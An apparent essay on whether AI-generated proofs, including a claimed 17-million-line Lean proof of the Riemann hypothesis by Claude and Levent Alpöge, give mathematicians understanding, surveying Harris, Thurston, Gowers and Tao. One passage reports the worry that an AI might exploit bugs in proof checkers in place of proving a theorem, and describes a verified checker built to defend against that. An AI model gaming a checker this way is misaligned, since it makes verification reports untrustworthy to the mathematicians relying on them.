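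The two also differ over how far to trust their colleagues. Thurston relied on the community's habits of critical thought. In *Automation compels mathematicians to reflect on our values* (*Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society*, 2024), Harris criticized mathematicians for failing to "live deliberately", a phrase from Thoreau's *Walden*. He complained that they were contemplating a mechanical future for their subject without paying attention to the debates about technology and AI in the rest of society.

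### What is understanding?

Neither Harris nor Thurston defines understanding, though each values it most. Thurston called it "an individual and internal matter" that is hard to be fully aware of, and half-seriously defined mathematicians as the humans who advance human understanding of mathematics. That definition excludes machines, so it can't help anyone decide whether machines understand.

Harris considers more accounts of understanding. In the Boston Review essay, he cites recent work by several philosophers, among them Jeremy Avigad, and quotes three accounts. On the first, to understand a proof is to reconstruct its underlying plan. On the second, it is to have the abilities that let a person reason successfully. On the third, understanding is a relation between an agent and a part of mathematics, and it typically involves unification, abstraction, visualization and mechanisms but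 doesn't reduce to any one of them. He doesn't choose among them because the philosophers disagree and he suspects that understanding can't easily be analyzed this way. He cites Hannah Arendt's reading of Aristotle, on which the contents of intuitive understanding "cannot be rendered in speech". He also remarks that whether AI mathematicians understand as people do, understand in some alien way, or don't need to understand may depend on which philosopher one prefers.

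If understanding can't be put into words, it is hard to see how a written proof carries it from one person to another, which Harris says is the purpose of a proof. Thurston has a partial answer, because he thought mathematicians convey much of their understanding in person, with gestures, pictures and even sound effects. He also judged his own success by what others could do afterwards, such as find new proofs. That test is workable, but it measures ability, and a machine might pass it. If Harris wants to exclude machines regardless of what they can do, he needs a criterion beyond ability, and he has not given one.

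It is unclear how many mathematicians share Harris's and Thurston's views. Harris reports that the word "understand" appears in the abstracts of nine out of ten grant proposals from his department to the National Science Foundation this year, which is evidence about one department and about how people write grant proposals. Hanna and Larvor counted more than 900 citations of Thurston's essay and complain that many writers treat it as representing the profession's views. They describe an experiment in which Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians to rate a proof from a book of famously beautiful ones. The answers fell into three quite different groups, and most of the mathematicians rated the proof below the midpoint for beauty. In another study, 29 of 109 mathematicians judged a short calculus proof valid and 80 judged it invalid.

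The figures don't refute Thurston, because the people in these studies worked alone and his claim was about what mathematicians achieve by talking to each other. But they do mean that his view can't be taken as everyone's. John Harrison of Intel, for instance, called the social process that Thurston admired "an anachronism to be swept away by formalization". Thurston himself had warned readers not to assume that mathematicians share one theory or practice of proof.

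### The Leiden Declaration

In 2026 Harris got better evidence of what his colleagues think. After a workshop in Leiden in September 2025, he and fifteen other participants spent eight months drafting a statement of principles, the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which they released on 2 June. They wrote that proofs give the highest degree of certainty and impart "understanding of why their conclusions are true". In principle, they added, nobody should need proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand a proof. They warned that a broader understanding of the field might be "permanently lost" because of automation. They want mathematical organizations to consider requiring human descriptions of the central arguments that automated tools produce.

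Harris reads his own economic views into the Leiden Declaration, suggesting in the Boston Review essay that "autonomy" be read as "unalienated labor". Signatories did not have to agree with that. The declaration also contains advice that is hard to reconcile with his other writing. It encourages authors to help reviewers by providing formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate", but two months later Harris was wondering whether to forbid anyone to formalize his papers.

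The International Mathematical Union, Terence Tao and Peter Scholze endorsed the Leiden Declaration. Harris (2026) reports in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that more than 2,100 people had signed it by 11 June, and its *Signatories* page later listed 4,443. Harris writes in the Boston Review essay that the drafters ranged from people who avoid AI entirely to people who work with industry labs. But hardly anyone from the AI industry signed. Harris found no signatory who listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon by the end of July. He inferred in Silicon Reckoner that the industry was hostile, although employees may have had other reasons for not signing.

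Thomas Hales declined to sign the Leiden Declaration because of a clause that reserves credit and responsibility for humans. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who had attended the workshop, had the same doubt. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he imagined an AI that solves problems by itself, has its solutions formalized automatically, and explains the ideas well to anyone who asks. He couldn't see what a human would then take credit for. Harris answered in Silicon Reckoner that authorship is a social convention, which people will settle by political means. He thinks an author must intend to be one, so if a pile of blocks fell over and happened to spell out a proof, the blocks would not be its author.

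However, Gowers is closer to Thurston on understanding than the disagreement suggests. He mainly fears that people will stop spending the years it takes to become experts, and that the literature will keep growing with nobody left who knows what to do with it. Thurston had watched something similar happen to foliations. Gowers would therefore change who gets the credit. If one person gets a solution from a language model with a single prompt and another works out how to explain it to other mathematicians, he thinks most of the credit should go to the one who explains it.

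## Do machine-generated proofs give mathematicians what they value?

Gowers also supplied the no-coincidence principle, which Harris uses to explain what mathematicians want from a proof. The principle is that if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For instance, e raised to the power π√163 is within a trillionth of a whole number, and the theory of a special kind of elliptic curve explains why. In the Boston Review essay, Harris adds that when there is no outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for that too. He thinks this is why the Riemann hypothesis mattered so much. It implies that the primes are, in a certain sense, distributed as randomly as possible, and if they weren't, mathematicians would want to know why.

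Harris's addition is weaker than Gowers's principle. Arithmetic determines every prime, so it is fair to ask why the primes look random, whereas nobody looks for a special reason when a thousand coin tosses come out roughly half heads. Harris also points out that computers had already confirmed the hypothesis well enough for any commercial purpose, so mathematicians mainly still lacked the reason for it.

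He doubts that AI companies will supply reasons of this kind. He believes that people can establish understanding only within a shared culture, and he complains that commercial secrecy hides how much human work lies behind a result. One of his examples is Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system that proved a theorem in algebraic geometry in March 2026, supposedly without human help. About a quarter of the 28 people who signed the article introducing Aletheia were mathematicians, and nondisclosure agreements cover the details of its training.

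### First Proof

Harris's evidence for both doubts comes largely from First Proof, an experiment in which an international group of prominent mathematicians set ten problems for AI systems because they thought the industry was neglecting research-level questions. In February 2026 OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted solutions, and each claimed to have solved most of them. Harris reports that First Proof criticized both companies for a lack of transparency, and DeepMind especially for "undisclosed human guidance", which broke the rules.

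The team was most surprised by how hard it was to communicate with the systems. Andrew Blumberg, a team member, told Harris that mathematicians tend to assume a colleague wrote a proof in good faith, because the colleague has a reputation to lose. Machines have no reputation, he said, so they can produce "an endless succession of wrong proofs". Harris concludes that understanding takes more than translation from one language into another.

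Blumberg's point is about trust, and it doesn't establish Harris's conclusion about understanding. A referee who can't assume good faith has to check every line, which is exhausting, but a proof assistant can take over that job. The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because if people secretly helped, the experiment can't measure what the machines do alone. Not knowing who helped matters much less to someone who only wants to learn from a solution.

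### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Harris wrote in June 2026 that many mathematicians dreaded an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis that would be a million lines long and a defeat for human understanding. The proof that Levent Alpöge released on 20 November was 17 million lines long.

As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, the Riemann hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, have real part 1/2. This would give the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can be from its expected value.

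Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used an unreleased version of Claude. By his account, he had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he steered the work towards one where they might settle the real problem. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* quotes him on what happened next: "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". They finished late on a Sunday night, and he published that Friday, before he had mastered much of the mathematics in the proof. He says that the method also proves the generalized Riemann hypothesis, the same claim for a larger family of functions.

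The checking took about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 modules of the code compiled without errors and that a checker written independently of Lean checked the entire proof in under 28 minutes. Alpöge's proof was also accepted by a new checker, con-leche. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that he wrote it because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Con-leche comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it can't accept a false proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) adds that dozens of people had compiled the code and that two separate tools had matched its theorem to the statement already in Mathlib.

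There is no comparable way to read it. Alpöge also generated a prose version, which Torres notes ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 50 pages every day, a reader would need about 13.7 years to finish it. Its first theorem began with the observation that a real number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. Alpöge thought it would be inappropriate to post such a document.

The length of the code doesn't show how long a good explanation would have to be. Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem also ran to millions of lines, yet Harris can outline that proof in five steps. But people knew those steps long before Claude wrote the code, and nobody has such an outline for the Riemann hypothesis.

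Alpöge has hinted at one. He describes the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogue of the hypothesis for certain equations over finite number systems. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting a double root twice, a triple root three times, and so on. Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a root of high multiplicity at every solution he wanted to count. If its degree is 1,000 and every solution is a tenfold root, there can be at most 100 solutions.

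Multiplicity is hard to find among the whole numbers, because it would mean something like differentiating them. Alpöge says Claude imitated it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Claude proposed a chain of about √X links for the primes up to X, or about a thousand links for the primes up to a million.

### What have number theorists learned from it?

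Machine-generated proofs seem to have given mathematicians very little of what they value so far. According to Quanta Magazine, experts can't make sense of Alpöge's outline, and one of them wrote that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Number theorists had a complete proof in 2026 but took its ideas seriously only because a computer had checked it, whereas in 1993 they believed Wiles because of his main ideas, a year before he had a complete proof.

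They do know roughly what mathematics it uses. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, one of Harris's old correspondents, sees most of the number theory of the last fifty years in it, and that Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, noticed much of the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry on a first look. That is Harris's own field, so he is better placed than most to read an explanation when one arrives. But recognizing the mathematics in the proof doesn't explain the result. Buzzard, whom McBurnett (2026) quotes in *After the heroes*, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

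On 1 December Jack Thorne, a number theorist at Cambridge, gave a talk on the proof. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. They clearly wanted an explanation, but by early December nobody appeared to have published a readable account of the whole argument. Alpöge has promised to write one and expects others to simplify the proof soon.

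Alessandro Masullo's 940-page text, sometimes mentioned in this connection, is a different proof attempt, written without AI. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had been reading it for months and giving Masullo extensive comments, and the plan was to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it. After Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted the draft from a meeting of the American Mathematical Society's leadership, but the society has no other connection with the text. Vakil (2026), in *Hurried Announcement*, wrote that it was "so far looking good". About eight hours later, as Torres records, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Masullo says it is far from ready, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

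Masullo's draft had much of what Harris and Blumberg find missing in machine-generated proofs: a human author, good faith, and a long exchange with an expert. But it still had problems that a friendly expert apparently hadn't caught in months. Conrad may yet help Masullo repair it, and number theorists may learn a good deal from it either way. For now, they can't cite it as proof of the hypothesis, although they can cite code that nobody has read.

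### Machine-generated proofs that people could read

Several other AI proofs of 2026 were much easier to read. On 2 December Anthropic posted a paper signed by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem. Every square matrix of complex numbers with at least two rows maps some line through the origin into itself. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable infinite-dimensional Hilbert space also maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. The answer is no, and the counterexample takes five pages, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

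A proof can be even shorter than that and still leave a mathematician wanting more. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps defined by polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). This map's Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. Another polynomial map undoes it by sending (x, y) to (x − y², y). The conjecture was that every polynomial map whose determinant is a constant other than zero can be undone by another polynomial map. A single map with such a determinant that sends two different points to the same place is enough to refute it.

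In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three variables, which an AI model had found. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that Buzzard woke in London the next morning to find it already verified. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. A reader who has multiplied out the polynomials knows that the conjecture is false, but not why such a map exists or how anyone would think of looking for it. Harris's distinction between checking and understanding therefore applies to very short proofs too.

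In other cases, mathematicians understood the proof quickly. In November a startup called Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which says roughly that, on most random inputs, quantum computers can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than classical computers need. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. In October OpenAI's system refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

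Alpöge's work on fluids is perhaps the best comparison. In September he and Tristan Buckmaster proved, with a great deal of AI input, that solutions of several important fluid equations can blow up in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) wrote on Mastodon that the two had spent weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form. Buckmaster explained the key ideas to him over the phone, which Tao called "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities". Tao could then describe the strategy in a paragraph. Small, rapidly varying corrections are repeatedly added to a solution, and the slower parts of the flow amplify each one until it takes over. Nobody has managed to give such a short description of the Riemann proof's strategy.

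These examples count against the strongest version of Harris's doubt, since experts did come to understand arguments that a machine found. But they also suggest he is right about shared culture, because Tao learned what made the fluid proof work from a colleague who knew what he would want to know.

### Is an unintelligible proof a proof?

Some philosophers think "proof" is the wrong word for what Alpöge released. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, observe that a proof gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's testimony. Mathematicians trust one another in practice, but in principle any of them can check a proof alone. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof can provide such a reason only if people can grasp it and share it. By their definition, a proof must also give people insight, so Alpöge's code doesn't qualify.

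The argument from testimony doesn't get them that far. Dozens of people have checked Alpöge's code on their own computers without taking his word or Claude's, although they did have to trust their software. In principle, somebody could also read the prose version, which would take 14 years. Most of its steps would presumably be as easy as the remark about numbers other than 1/2. That reader would have checked the proof without anyone's help and might still have no idea why the hypothesis is true, much like Bonsall with a printout of every map. So De Toffoli and Duede need their requirement of insight as a separate premise. Harris and Thurston would both find that requirement attractive, but it is a claim about what mathematicians should value, and one can accept it and still call the code a proof.

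Those who welcome the result stress that it is useful to know the hypothesis is true. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians have proved hundreds of theorems that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". In 1976, for example, Lowell Schoenfeld proved, assuming the hypothesis, that the number of primes up to x differs from a standard estimate by less than √x log x / (8π) for x ≥ 2,657. For x = 10⁴⁰, that makes the estimate correct to about 17 digits. Alpöge's proof made Schoenfeld's bound unconditional, whether or not anyone understands the proof.

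They also expect understanding to follow. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Niels Henrik Abel's original proof that no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree, while Évariste Galois's way of thinking about them transformed algebra. The first proof of a theorem is often a poor guide to why it is true. Torres reports that Aaronson expects distilling the Riemann proof to take years, which seems a reasonable guess. The same work took days for the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but the Riemann argument appears to draw on far more mathematics.

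However, someone has to want to do this work. Thurston's experience with foliations suggests that people may leave a field once someone else has proved the theorems. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes giving a new and compelling "motivated explanation" the kind of academic credit traditionally given for solving an open problem. Grant Sanderson makes mathematical videos for a large audience, so he has a personal interest in this proposal, but it is close to what Gowers suggested. According to Quanta Magazine, a new preprint server, Hexagon, already asks contributors how much of a paper they understand.

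### Tao's view and Harris's reply

Tao welcomes machine-generated proofs and shares much of Harris's concern about understanding. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, write that mathematicians judge an argument partly by its "smell". A good argument shows why the conclusion holds and which parts matter most, which helps readers see how the method might extend to other problems. They warned in March that an AI trained only for formal correctness could produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but give far less insight than expected.

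The Riemann proof came eight months later. Tao responded in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which ranks three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were, with a readable proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow first and the Riemann proof last. This ranking treats understanding as a later stage of the same work, one the Riemann proof hasn't reached. In his July lecture, *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Tao had already urged mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to prove something and more on digestion. McBurnett quotes him as saying that the last stage is to give a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".

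Tao had been more optimistic in an article for the January 2025 *Notices of the American Mathematical Society*. He predicted large collaborations in which "project managers" would divide a proof into pieces and others would work on single pieces without the expertise to understand the whole. In his reply, *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs*, Harris conceded that Tao made "a pretty good case" but objected to what he had left out, including the environmental impact and the companies that decide what to build. Harris also complained that Tao's phrase "as technology advances" made the technology sound like a self-driving bulldozer. He recalled Gaspard de Prony, who organized the calculation of enormous mathematical tables in the 1790s and marvelled that the least intelligent workers made the fewest mistakes.

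The comparison with de Prony's workers does not fit the Riemann hypothesis proof very well, because Claude did most of the technical work instead of a crowd of human calculators. Tao's project managers were supposed to know how the pieces fit together, but Alpöge, who was the closest to a manager here, says he has little mastery of some of the theory on which the proof depends. Harris's complaint about the companies applies better. Anyone can download the proof, but Alpöge found it with a model that Anthropic had not released, and he consulted the company's leadership about when he could announce it.
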